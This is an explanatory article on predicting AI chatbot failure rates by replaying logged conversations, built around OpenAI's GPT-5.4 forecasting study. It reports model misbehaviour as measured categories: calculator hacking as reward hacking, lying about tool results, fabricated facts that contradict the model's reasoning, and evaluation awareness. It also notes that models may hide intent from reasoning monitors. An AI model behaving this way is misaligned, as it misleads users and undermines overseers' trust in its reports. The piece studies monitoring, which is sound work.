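The graders that Williams and colleagues used must be far more accurate than the one in this example. Their Mental Health grader flagged 5.2 of every 100,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. That number includes any false alarms, so the grader wrongly flagged at most about 0.005% of harmless replies, roughly a twentieth of the 0.1% assumed above. We can't tell from the rate alone how many of the flags were correct. Williams and colleagues describe their measurement procedures as validated but possibly imperfect.

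A grader's test results can overstate its precision in production. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, tested language models as graders on a set in which problematic replies were more common than in production. GPT-5 did better than the older models o3 and o1 on F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real problems found). That supports using GPT-5 as a grader, but precision depends heavily on how common the problem is. The grader with the 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set where half the replies were bad, but below 5% in production.

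A grader may also make different mistakes on the two versions. Under the revised norm, the candidate learns to name the woman's belief about the printer pages and contradict it. A careless grader might flag this reply because it mentions the belief, while passing an old reply that agreed more vaguely. Grading both versions the same way doesn't remove this error, so the developer should check the grader against human labels for replies from both.

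### Graders that read the model's reasoning

For some categories, the grader can't classify a reply from its words alone. Williams and colleagues count a reply under Fabricated Facts if it presents something as true although the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, indicates otherwise. A reply with a wrong date looks the same whether the model was mistaken or made the date up. The grader therefore receives the full reasoning for this and the other misalignment categories, but not for the disallowed-content categories, where the harm is in the reply itself.

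The count then depends on how openly the model reasons. If a revision makes the reasoning shorter, the grader may find fewer admissions, which would lower the measured rate even if users receive just as many invented facts. The two-by-two table wouldn't reveal this, because both versions use the same definition and only the available evidence has changed. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intent. OpenAI is also studying how training and architecture affect how useful this reasoning is for oversight, according to its *Research and releases*.

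A developer can check how much the reasoning matters by grading the same replies with and without it. Williams and colleagues tried this with replays of WildChat, the public collection of older conversations. The estimated rates of misalignment differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader saw the reasoning and 3.1 when it didn't, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The result is encouraging for outside researchers, who usually can't see the raw reasoning, but it is an average across categories that differ. The category for evaluation awareness covers only what the model writes in its reasoning, so a grader can't apply it without seeing that reasoning.

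### Violations that no category covered

Sheahan looked for signs of trouble in users' messages to find violations that no grader was checking for. Reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened, then judged whether ChatGPT had done something that might explain it. Sheahan also grouped the findings into themes. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec.

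In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows without asking for clarification or suggesting a backup. The user then complained that all their data was gone. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been difficult to detect without this complaint. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. Each offer was harmless alone, so a grader that labels only the last reply would miss the problem unless it was instructed to look for repetition.

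The search can also reveal gaps in the norms. Sheahan classified the repeated offers as only a borderline violation. In another conversation, ChatGPT helped write a message asking someone for a gift card, which looked like a possible romance scam. Sheahan considered this likely misuse by the user but probably not a violation of the Model Spec. The search found it by luck, because the begging messages the user wanted rewritten sounded distressed.

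Worsening sentiment is a useful clue, but searching only the conversations that show it could miss most violations. If it occurred in 10% of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would include only about 18% of the conversations with violations. It is also a poor clue for the two categories at the start of this section, because users may be pleased when the model confirms their delusions or when they are becoming too attached to the model.

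A developer has to run this search on the logs, because no user has answered the new replies in a replay. The search can still suggest new categories for the replay. For example, once the developer has written a grader for repeated offers, it can apply the grader to both the old version's replies and the candidate's. Without this baseline, an old fault that nobody had counted could look like one the revision caused.

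## How accurate have forecasts from replayed conversations been?

So far, replay has been fairly good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common, but worse at predicting how common it would be. In the main study, where the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcome, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming the new model would fail exactly as often as the old one.

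### The GPT-5.4 study

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to conversation prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment and used the replies to forecast GPT-5.4's failure rate in 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, hate and help with violent crime. Eight cover misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done, and one counts replies whose reasoning mentions being in a test. The team compared the forecasts with the rates in about 700,000 real conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026. The same graders labelled the replays and the real replies, so a forecast can look accurate even if the graders make the same mistakes in both.

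The researchers also produced forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only after those models had been in use. These forecasts are weaker evidence because the team could already look up the actual results.

A forecast is worth its cost only if it beats something cheaper, so the team registered two comparisons in advance. The first hypothesis was that replay would be more accurate than the previous-rate baseline, which forecasts for each category whatever rate GPT-5.2 had in real use. The second was that it would be more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts. (A third hypothesis, that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of 100,000 replies, concerned the audit, which found none.)

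Challenging Prompts measures failure rates on hard cases, so the researchers had to convert them into rates for ordinary traffic. For each of the nine categories the set covers, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For hate, these models failed on 11.7%, 15.9% and 2.1% of the hard prompts, while their real rates were 11.4, 38.0 and 17.8 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the prompts, which corresponds to 18.6 per 100,000 on the fitted line. The replay forecast was 25.1, and the real rate was 39.0.

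A line fitted to three points is a fragile baseline. The line for hate is almost flat, so doubling the failure rate on the hard prompts would raise the estimate by only about 12%.

### Scoring a forecast

Most of the results use multiplicative error, which is the larger of forecast ÷ realised and realised ÷ forecast, so a perfect forecast scores 1x. For sexual content, the forecast rate was 92.1 and the realised rate was 110.2, an error of 1.2x.

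The team applies the Jeffreys smoothing described earlier, (K + ½)/(N + 1), to every count so that the ratio stays finite. Two failures in 200,000 replies therefore become 1.25 per 100,000 instead of 1.

For the two registered comparisons, the researchers used a different score, the binomial negative log-likelihood. It measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. If p is the forecast rate and K of N real replies fail, the score is

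−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)],

which they divide by N. Lower is better. Suppose a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies. Before the division, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 scores 102.1, a forecast of 5 scores 104.0 and a forecast of 20 scores 105.2.

This score suits a statistical test, but it penalizes a forecast that is off by a factor of two ten times as much when the failure is ten times as common. An average over 20 categories therefore depends mostly on the common ones. The score also penalizes a forecast of double the real rate more than a forecast of half, although a cautious developer would rather overestimate harm than underestimate it.

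### Did replay get the direction right?

Replay and Challenging Prompts each predicted whether nine categories of failure would become more or less common across three releases, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by at least 1.5x. The first two rows of the table come from Williams and colleagues, and the last two repeat the count without extremism, using their published case-by-case results.

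| Cases | Replay right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of at least 1.5x | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Changes of at least 1.5x, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All changes, without extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Extremism matters this much because no model failed any of the test's extremism prompts. The test therefore predicted no change each time, which was scored as wrong. This scoring is fair in one way, since a test on which every model scores 100% is no use for forecasting. However, replay's three correct answers rest on very little evidence. For GPT-5.1, replay's extremism rate rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000, which would mean two flagged replies instead of one in 200,000. Excluding extremism, replay has a modest lead on large changes and almost none overall.

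Challenging Prompts covers only disallowed content. When the researchers also included the misalignment categories, replay predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

The opening summary of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives replay's accuracy as 92% but omits that this figure covers only large changes. Accuracy over all 27 cases was 74%.

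Picking out the large changes is also a problem because a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large, only which ones replay forecasts to be large. On the published rates, replay forecast a change of at least 1.5x in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10. Both mistakes were for GPT-5.2. Replay forecast that its help with violent crime would fall by more than half, from 14.8 to 6.2 per 100,000, but the real rate rose from 19.7 to 24.9. It also forecast a large fall in graphic violence, where the real rate barely moved. Ten out of 12 is still a good record, which guessing would match or beat only about 2% of the time if the cases were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because a release that makes a model more permissive can raise the rates in several categories at once.

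### How close were the rates?

There were 20 forecasts for each of the three releases, 60 in all. Their correlation with the actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a line. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5x, so if the actual rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

These figures are less impressive than they sound because some failures are always common and others always rare, so any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. The next table compares replay with the previous-rate baseline on the 20 GPT-5.4 categories. Its figures, except those in the last row, are calculated from the published rates.

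| GPT-5.4, 20 categories | Replay | Previous-rate baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with realised rates (log scale) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median multiplicative error | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Forecasts within 2x | 15 | 13 |
| Largest error | 21x | 5x to 6x |
| Better log-likelihood score | 11 | 9 |

On the registered test, replay's average score was slightly worse than the baseline's. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers reversed the signs of the 20 score differences in every possible combination. About 66% of the combinations favoured replay at least as much as the real result did (p = 0.66), so the study does not support the first hypothesis.

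Three categories largely decide that average. Replay did badly on Fabricated Facts, forecasting 127 per 100,000 when the realised rate was 322 and the previous rate had been 268. It gained almost as much on Lying About Tools as it lost there, and lost again on Calculator Hacking. The other 17 categories nearly cancel out. Replay would have had the better average without Fabricated Facts and been much further behind without Lying About Tools. With most of the weight on a few categories, 20 are too few to show which method is better or that the two are equally good.

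Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which favours a baseline that predicts no change. Replay had a smaller error than the baseline in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5x, and in three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that the large changes are the ones that matter for a release, but selecting those categories guarantees that the baseline is wrong by at least 1.5x in each, which partly explains the eight out of 11. The three out of nine is unfair to replay because the baseline's error is below 1.5x in all of those categories.

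The previous-rate baseline assumes that revising a norm will have no effect, so it can't help a developer choose between two drafts, even when it is accurate. The comparison does show that small forecast changes deserve little confidence. If replay forecasts that a revision will cut a failure from 12 to 10 per 100,000, the typical error is larger than the forecast change, and the developer has little reason to believe in the improvement.

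In eight of the 11 disallowed-content categories, GPT-5.4's real rate was higher than both the replay forecast and the previous rate. A developer with a maximum acceptable rate could have wrongly expected the model to stay under it. For harassment, the replay forecast was below 50 per 100,000, but the real rate was 63.4.

### Lying About Tools and Calculator Hacking

Replay's largest gain in log-likelihood score over the previous-rate baseline and its largest multiplicative error both concern how GPT-5.4 describes its use of tools. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

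| Category | Replay forecast | Realised rate | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying About Tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Calculator Hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

A reply counts as Lying About Tools if it misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. For example, a model might tell a user it has checked the train times when its search failed. Such replies became about three times as common with GPT-5.4, and replay forecast the new rate to within 5%. The previous-rate baseline would have missed about 140 more false statements per 100,000 replies. This is the study's strongest single case for replay, because OpenAI could have known about the rise before any user encountered it.

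In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic disguised as a web search. Someone who asks for the monthly payment on a loan might get the right number but wrongly believe it came from a web page. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, behaviour that earns a model credit in training without doing what its developers wanted.

The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it had the highest rate of any misalignment that OpenAI measured in these releases. By GPT-5.2 the rate had fallen to 11.0 per 100,000. Replay forecast a further fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate tripled. A developer who trusted the forecast might have concluded that the problem was almost gone and stopped working on it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that an error this large limits how far anyone can trust the current version of the method. They attribute the error mainly to differences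 between the replay setting and the real product.

Lying About Tools shows that replay can handle some faults involving tools. Results may differ between these faults because a model can invent a search result whether or not its tools work normally, whereas it can misuse a browser as a calculator only if the replay gives it a browser that behaves like the real one. The study doesn't test this explanation.

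The retrospective audit of GPT-5.1 would have exposed calculator hacking before release, even though the forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 failed. Both results are possible because an audit can discover a fault from a handful of clear examples, without estimating its rate accurately. But the replay must still produce those examples. At the rate forecast for GPT-5.4, 200,000 replies would contain only three or four cases of calculator hacking, compared with about 70 at the real rate. If the behaviour had been new in GPT-5.4, an audit could easily have missed it.

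### The forecasts changed after release

The researchers replaced their March forecasts in April, before seeing the real rates, and later found mistakes in two of the inputs. Williams and colleagues report the results at each stage:

| Stage | Better than previous rate | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
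| Final, inputs corrected after outcomes were known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

One mistake was copying GPT-5.2's real rate for Fabricated Facts as 74 instead of 267.7 per 100,000, which made the previous-rate baseline look much worse than it was. Correcting this explains essentially all of the change from 0.20 to 0.66. The first hypothesis would have failed with or without the correction.

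The other mistake was in the calculation that turned Challenging Prompts results into forecasts. Correcting it improved that baseline's results. With nine categories there are only 512 ways to reverse the signs, and the number that favoured replay at least as much as the real result rose from three to 24, which gives p = 0.047. That is just under the usual 5% threshold. The researchers had no obvious motive to make this correction, since it weakened their own case, but they made it after seeing the outcomes, so the test can't be treated as planned in advance. They say that the result should not count as confirmatory.

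Replay's remaining advantage comes almost entirely from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. In non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed all the hard prompts, so the fitted line gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. The scores behind that line were also unstable. OpenAI listed GPT-5.1 as safe on 83.7% of these prompts in March, but on 99.0% in the GPT-5.5 system card a month later. Replay's advantage may therefore come more from a poor conversion of Challenging Prompts scores into rates than from any weakness in the prompts themselves.

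The March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI had when it decided to release the model, did not beat either baseline at the 5% level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives these forecasts for the 11 disallowed-content categories as percentages of safe replies, which convert to rates per 100,000. Five of the forecasts are below.

| Category | System card, March | Revised forecast, April | Realised rate |
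|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 46.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 20.1 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 22.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 2.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Across all 11 categories, the median error was about 1.9x for the system card and 1.6x for the April forecasts. The revision brought eight forecasts closer to the real rate and moved three further away.

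The gap is larger for the direction of change. Comparing the card's rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gives the correct direction in only four of the 11 categories. For hate, the card indicated a fall from 27.1 to 20.1, but the real rate more than doubled. The revised replay correctly predicted an increase. The well-known figure of 12 out of 13 therefore describes an improved version of the method that OpenAI didn't have when it needed to decide about GPT-5.4.

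Some of the gap may come from differences in sampling or grading, since the card puts GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content at 59.5 per 100,000 and the later study measured 88.7. OpenAI used the card's estimates mainly to look for large regressions, and concluded that "very significant increases" were unlikely. Whether that was correct depends on what counts as "very significant". Hate rose 2.2x and extremism more than 5x, although extremism remained below 5 per 100,000.

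OpenAI described the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered when it announced the method in June 2026, but didn't mention that it had revised them after release. The July version of the study is more reliable.

### Later releases and outside checks

The record of forecast accuracy covers only one release, and the next release didn't add to it. OpenAI used replay again for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when it still called the pipeline experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed the pipeline so much that it could no longer fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to prioritize such checks in future.

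The harassment figures show how much changes in measurement can shift the estimates. The April card estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies might violate the policy. The July card forecasts 8.6 for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but finds no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the roughly sixfold drop must come from the measurement. If a developer improves its replay with every release, its forecasts may get better each time, but nobody can build up a record of their accuracy. One remedy would be to keep the old graders and pipeline and run them again after release, alongside the new ones.

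For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI made a more cautious forecast. It compared replayed GPT-5.6 Sol with replayed GPT-5.5, which removes errors common to both, and found only two differences too large to be likely by chance. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad mental health replies would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a significance level of 10% and didn't correct for the number of categories, so about one comparison in ten would pass even if nothing had changed. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations also gave rates close to the real ones, with a median error of 1.2x. This suggests the replay is realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast, because the conversations came from the model's own deployment.

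No independent replication appears to exist yet. Outsiders can make these forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations. When Williams and colleagues did so, the average error was 2.44x, against 1.75x with recent production data, and they used the replays to identify the better of two models correctly 63.9% of the time. But they could calculate those errors only because they had OpenAI's real rates, so an outside group would still depend on the developer to check its forecasts.

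## Can a replay show how users would have responded?

A replay ends with the candidate's reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted to it. The log records only the user's reaction to the old model's reply. The woman with the printer pages may have thanked the old model for believing her, but she never read the candidate's reply, so nobody knows whether she would have argued, closed the window or phoned a friend. A developer can only estimate her reaction, and the available methods are still poor at it.

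### What the log leaves out

Write a conversation as u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂ and so on, where each u is a message from the user and each a is a reply from the model. If Y is the released model, the probability of a conversation with two messages and two replies is

P(u₁) × Y(a₁ | u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁, a₁) × Y(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂).

Here Y(a₁ | u₁) is the probability that the model writes a₁ after reading u₁, and P(u₂ | u₁, a₁) is the probability that the user writes u₂ after reading a₁. Each further turn adds one factor of each kind. The formula for a candidate model X has X in place of Y. The developer can run either model on any text, but it can't do the same with the user. The log only contains what users wrote after Y's replies. If X writes something that Y would never have written, the log has no example of a user's response to it.

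A replay from a prefix that ends with u₂ replaces only the last factor:

P(u₁) × Y(a₁ | u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁, a₁) × X(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂).

The candidate writes a₂ in reply to u₂, but u₂ is the user's response to the old model's a₁. In real use the candidate would have written its own a₁, and the user might then have asked something different. The replay therefore lacks users' reactions to the candidate both before and after the new reply. If the prefix contains only an opening message, no earlier reactions are missing. The replay then gives P(u₁) × X(a₁ | u₁), which matches real use as long as the same kinds of people open with the same kinds of messages.

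Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation and acknowledge that it may miss how users and the model adapt to each other.

### Twenty unsafe replies or twenty-six?

In a hypothetical case, a developer samples 1,000 replies to questions about poisons, and 50 of the old model's replies are unsafe. The developer revises the norm and replays the prefixes. The candidate answers 30 of the 50 safely and makes no new mistakes, so the forecast is 20 unsafe replies per 1,000, a fall of 60%.

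After release, 40% of the 30 users who now get a safe reply rephrase their question. That is 12 people. Half of them succeed, perhaps by explaining that they are writing a crime novel. The number of unsafe replies is then

20 + 30 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 26,

and the fall is 48%. (The retries also add 12 replies to the total, so the exact rate is 26 in 1,012, or 25.7 per 1,000.) If the users whose retry fails keep trying, with the same chances each time, the expected number rises to 27.5. The grader made no errors in this example and the replay setting was perfect, so neither a better grader nor a larger sample would have corrected the forecast.

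A replay can also count failures that would not have happened in real use. Suppose that 10 of the old model's 50 unsafe replies answered follow-up questions, such as a question about the dose after the model had named a poison. The replay gives the candidate these prefixes with the old model's earlier unsafe reply in them, which may lead the candidate to answer unsafely too. With real users, the candidate would often have handled the earlier question safely, and the user might never have asked about the dose. Without information about users' reactions, the developer doesn't know whether its forecast is too low or too high.

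The 18 users who don't rephrase look identical in the replay, but their lives may go very differently:

- One leaves and puts the same question to a less careful chatbot.
- Another calls the crisis line that the candidate mentioned.
- A third was only curious and forgets about it.

The difference between the first two is the reason to have a norm about self-harm. Growing reliance is even harder to see, because it can develop over weeks and many separate conversations. Someone may talk to the model every night and gradually stop seeing friends, even though a grader would flag none of the replies.

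### Why the methods for click logs fail on text

Websites had the same problem before chatbots did. A news site shows each visitor one article and records whether the visitor clicks. A new selection algorithm would often have shown a different article, and no one can tell from the log whether the visitor would have clicked on that one.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, offer a solution that they also call replay, although it works differently. They go through the log visit by visit and run the new algorithm to see which article it would show. If it picks the article the visitor saw, they keep the visit and the record of whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise they discard the visit.

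The method requires some randomness in the original choices. If the site picked each article at random from K candidates, the new algorithm's choice matches the logged one on about one visit in K, however the algorithm chooses. The matching visits are then a fair sample of all visits, and Li and colleagues prove that the retained events have the same distribution as in a live run. The replay discards the other visits, so with 20 articles, a million visits leave about 50,000. On Yahoo's front page, the estimates agreed well with live tests.

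A chatbot composes its replies instead of choosing from a list of 20, so two versions will almost never write the same 200 words, except for stock replies such as a fixed refusal. A developer who kept only the matches would be left mostly with conversations that the revision didn't affect. The proof also assumes that visits are independent, so the article one visitor sees doesn't affect the next visit, but in a conversation each reply affects the next message.

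*Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) argues that replay is far from unbiased when content changes quickly, as it does on news sites. A news article stays active for a few hours to two days, and its click rate falls over that time. If an algorithm can learn from only one visit in 20 during replay, articles age 20 times as fast relative to the number of visits it can learn from. More data doesn't help, because later visits involve different articles and perhaps readers with different tastes.

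Importance weighting is a more flexible method. It keeps every logged conversation but gives more weight to those that the new model would have been more likely to produce. If y is 1 when a user rephrased and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of users who would rephrase under X is the average of w × y, where

w = X(a | h) / Y(a | h)

and h is the prefix. This requires overlap, meaning that Y must have had some chance of writing every reply that X might write. In principle overlap often exists, since a chatbot gives nearly every sequence of words a tiny probability. In practice the weights become useless, because the probability of a reply is a product over its tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model writes. Suppose that each token in a logged reply is only 0.9 times as likely under X as under Y. After 200 tokens the weight is

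0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000007,

or about 7 in 10 billion. Ten million such conversations would together count for less than a hundredth of one. If each token were instead 1.1 times as likely under X, a single conversation would have a weight of about 190 million and decide the whole estimate. With a ratio of 0.99, which would mean very similar models, the weight after one reply of 200 tokens is a manageable 0.13. After ten replies it is about 2 in a billion.

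Replay tests of chatbots avoid these difficulties because their result is the grader's label, which the developer can get for any reply the candidate writes. The news site's result is a click, which only the visitor can supply. The difficulties return if the developer wants to know what the user would do next.

A developer could get usable weights by comparing kinds of reply instead of exact words. Suppose that, given a certain prefix, the old model agrees with the user 80% of the time and gently disagrees 20% of the time, while the new one disagrees 95% of the time. A logged disagreement then gets a weight of 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, and a logged agreement gets 0.05 / 0.80, or about 0.06. The developer can estimate these percentages by running each model on the prefix many times. But the method assumes that users react the same way to every reply of a given kind, and people in distress may be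 very sensitive to wording. It also fails if the revised norm calls for a kind of reply the old model never gave.

### Letting a language model play the user

A developer can also continue the replay with a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person. Its instructions might describe the woman with the printer pages. It reads the conversation so far and writes the next message, and the candidate answers. The two take turns until the simulated user stops or the conversation reaches a limit. Li and colleagues avoided simulators for the news site because a simulator is only a rough approximation and adds its own errors.

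Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI stress-tested it with simulated difficult users in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Graders checked every reply instead of only the last one. Even an atypical simulated user can show that the model is capable of an unsafe reply by provoking one. To forecast how real users would respond, the simulated users would have to argue, rephrase and give up about as often as real people do.

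The evidence so far suggests that simulated users don't respond as real ones would. One problem is that they are too easily satisfied. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer service. Simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models didn't necessarily simulate users more realistically. This could make a revised norm look better than it is. A simulated version of the woman might thank the candidate for its honesty and promise to call a doctor, when the real woman would have felt betrayed and left.

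The result also depends on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. With simulated users, success rates were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones, so a developer couldn't correct them by adding a constant. Simulated users were least realistic when they stood in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A forecast of how users would respond to a norm could therefore be least accurate for people whom the developer's staff may also understand least well.

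Real users also vary more than simulated ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. For each conversation, a language model inferred the user's goal, and the simulator pursued it with a new assistant. Another model then described how the real and simulated users behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. Software sorted these descriptions into 500 groups, and Mehri and colleagues compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

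The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. The first row compares real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| humanlm-opinion, trained to imitate users | 0.247 | 0.531 |
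| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users much more than real users differed from each other. They missed some common behaviours and showed others that are rare among people. They were relatively good at making requests and giving background, but worse at matching people's style and turn-to-turn responses, which matter more for predicting a reaction. UserLM-8b's good result on writing is hard to interpret because its training data overlap with the test. A mix of simulators with complementary strengths was closer to real users than either simulator alone.

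Some of the gap may come from the difference in assistants. WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a newer Qwen model. People who get better answers have less to correct, so even perfect simulators might have behaved differently from the people in the log. The comparison between real users doesn't have this problem, because both groups used the older models. A fairer test would have the simulators talk to the original assistants.

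### Simulating one particular person

Mehri and colleagues compared groups of users, but a developer running a replay wants to know how the person in the log would have reacted. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tried to simulate individual users of coding agents from recordings of their sessions.

Resending the user's old messages doesn't work. If a user complained that the agent saved a change too early and the new agent waits, the complaint no longer makes sense. So Kim and colleagues have language models extract what the user wanted, what they would accept as a solution, and what led them to raise or drop each request. After each turn by the new agent, a simulator checks which requests the agent has satisfied and which have become relevant, then writes the next message in the user's style. It would complain about saving too early only if the new agent saved too early.

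The simulator was tested on 89 real sessions. When a language model compared the simulated replies with the real ones on a scale from 0 to 100, the simulator scored 53.2 for single replies and 44.9 for three in a row. The nearest rival scored 51.3 and 40.4. The lower score over three replies suggests that longer replays may be less accurate. The agent's turns in this test still came from the recording, so a conversation with a new agent could drift further.

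Another test checked whether the simulator could adapt by comparing an agent that repeated actions the user had objected to with one that avoided them. If the simulated user resembled the real one, the second agent should have done better after accounting for how many messages the user had to send. The second agent won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win, and no rival simulator gave a statistically significant result. This is good evidence that the simulator reacts to what the agent does. However, 52% of the simulator's replays contained at least one request for work that the real user never asked for, and 21% left out a request that still applied.

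Kim and colleagues also asked 16 people to judge simulations of themselves. Each provided a recording of a coding session and read replays of up to three turns with three agents. They marked 49% of the simulated messages as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Thirteen of the 16 agreed that the simulation asked for things and reacted to the agent as they would. Five found it wordier or more formal than they were, and three thought it kept insisting when they would have let the matter go.

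People are unusually good judges of simulations of themselves, but they can still be wrong. They may recognise their own tone in a message they would never have sent at that moment. As a control, researchers could mix in messages from a simulation of someone else and see whether participants reject them. The study also had only sixteen volunteers, and they judged messages about code. People can predict their own reactions more easily in that setting than after an unwelcome reply about their mental health.

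Kim and colleagues' simulated user doesn't react to anything for which the recording has no relevant evidence. They list this assumption among their limitations, and it is the biggest obstacle to testing a revised norm. If the old model always agreed with the woman about the printer, her log has no example of how she responds to disagreement. A simulator that sticks to her log would ignore the main change in the candidate's reply, and one that goes beyond it would have to base her reaction on other people's. They also assume that users accept whatever they don't object to and act only through the conversation, which would exclude a person who quietly leaves or calls a helpline.

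A developer can check a simulated user against a past release by giving the simulator the released model's real replies and comparing its reactions with those of the people who received them. The check might show, for example, that 10% of simulated users rephrase after a refusal, compared with 40% of real ones. In the invented poison case, that error would lower the forecast from 26 unsafe replies to 21.5. Without such a comparison, the developer can still give a range. If half of retries succeed and each person retries at most once, the forecast runs from 20 when nobody rephrases to 35 when everybody does.

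### Would more turns have improved OpenAI's forecasts?

Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. They don't publish the size of the effect, the number of turns or how they produced the users' messages, so this result has several possible explanations. Users' reactions may not matter much, but it's just as possible that the simulated messages were too unrealistic to help, or that the benefit was too small to notice beside other errors. In the poison case, for example, ignoring retries makes the forecast wrong by a factor of 1.3, which is less than the median error of 1.5x in OpenAI's forecasts.

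A comparison from the GPT-5.4 study is more informative. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations, which included users' real reactions to its earlier replies, and on prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, which included reactions to GPT-5.2. In every category, the rates from the two replays differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. That difference is the combined effect of everything that had changed in the conversations, including how people reacted to the new model.

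This is fairly reassuring for a release like GPT-5.4, but less so for a revision that makes the model refuse something it used to do, because people are more likely to change their behaviour when they stop getting what they want. Two changes could also have cancelled each other out, for instance if users pushed harder but fewer of them asked about the topic. The comparison also can't detect what people did outside ChatGPT. OpenAI describes as a major concern that what users write may shift, especially as they adapt to a new model's abilities. It mentions simulating more turns as a possible way to make the replay more realistic.

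### The Emotional Reliance miss

In the GPT-5.4 study, users seem to have adapted in one category, Emotional Reliance. Its real rate with GPT-5.2 was 12.6 per 100,000 replies. The replay forecast a rate of 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 32.1, about three times as high. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, roughly 21 were flagged, and sampling error would put the rate somewhere between 6.5 and 16.

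The study contains no direct evidence for the obvious explanation, that people grew closer to GPT-5.4 over the course of a conversation and drew it into replies that a one-turn replay couldn't produce. The category counts replies that encourage dependency, not how dependent users are. A model can give such replies to someone who feels no attachment, and people can become very attached without them.

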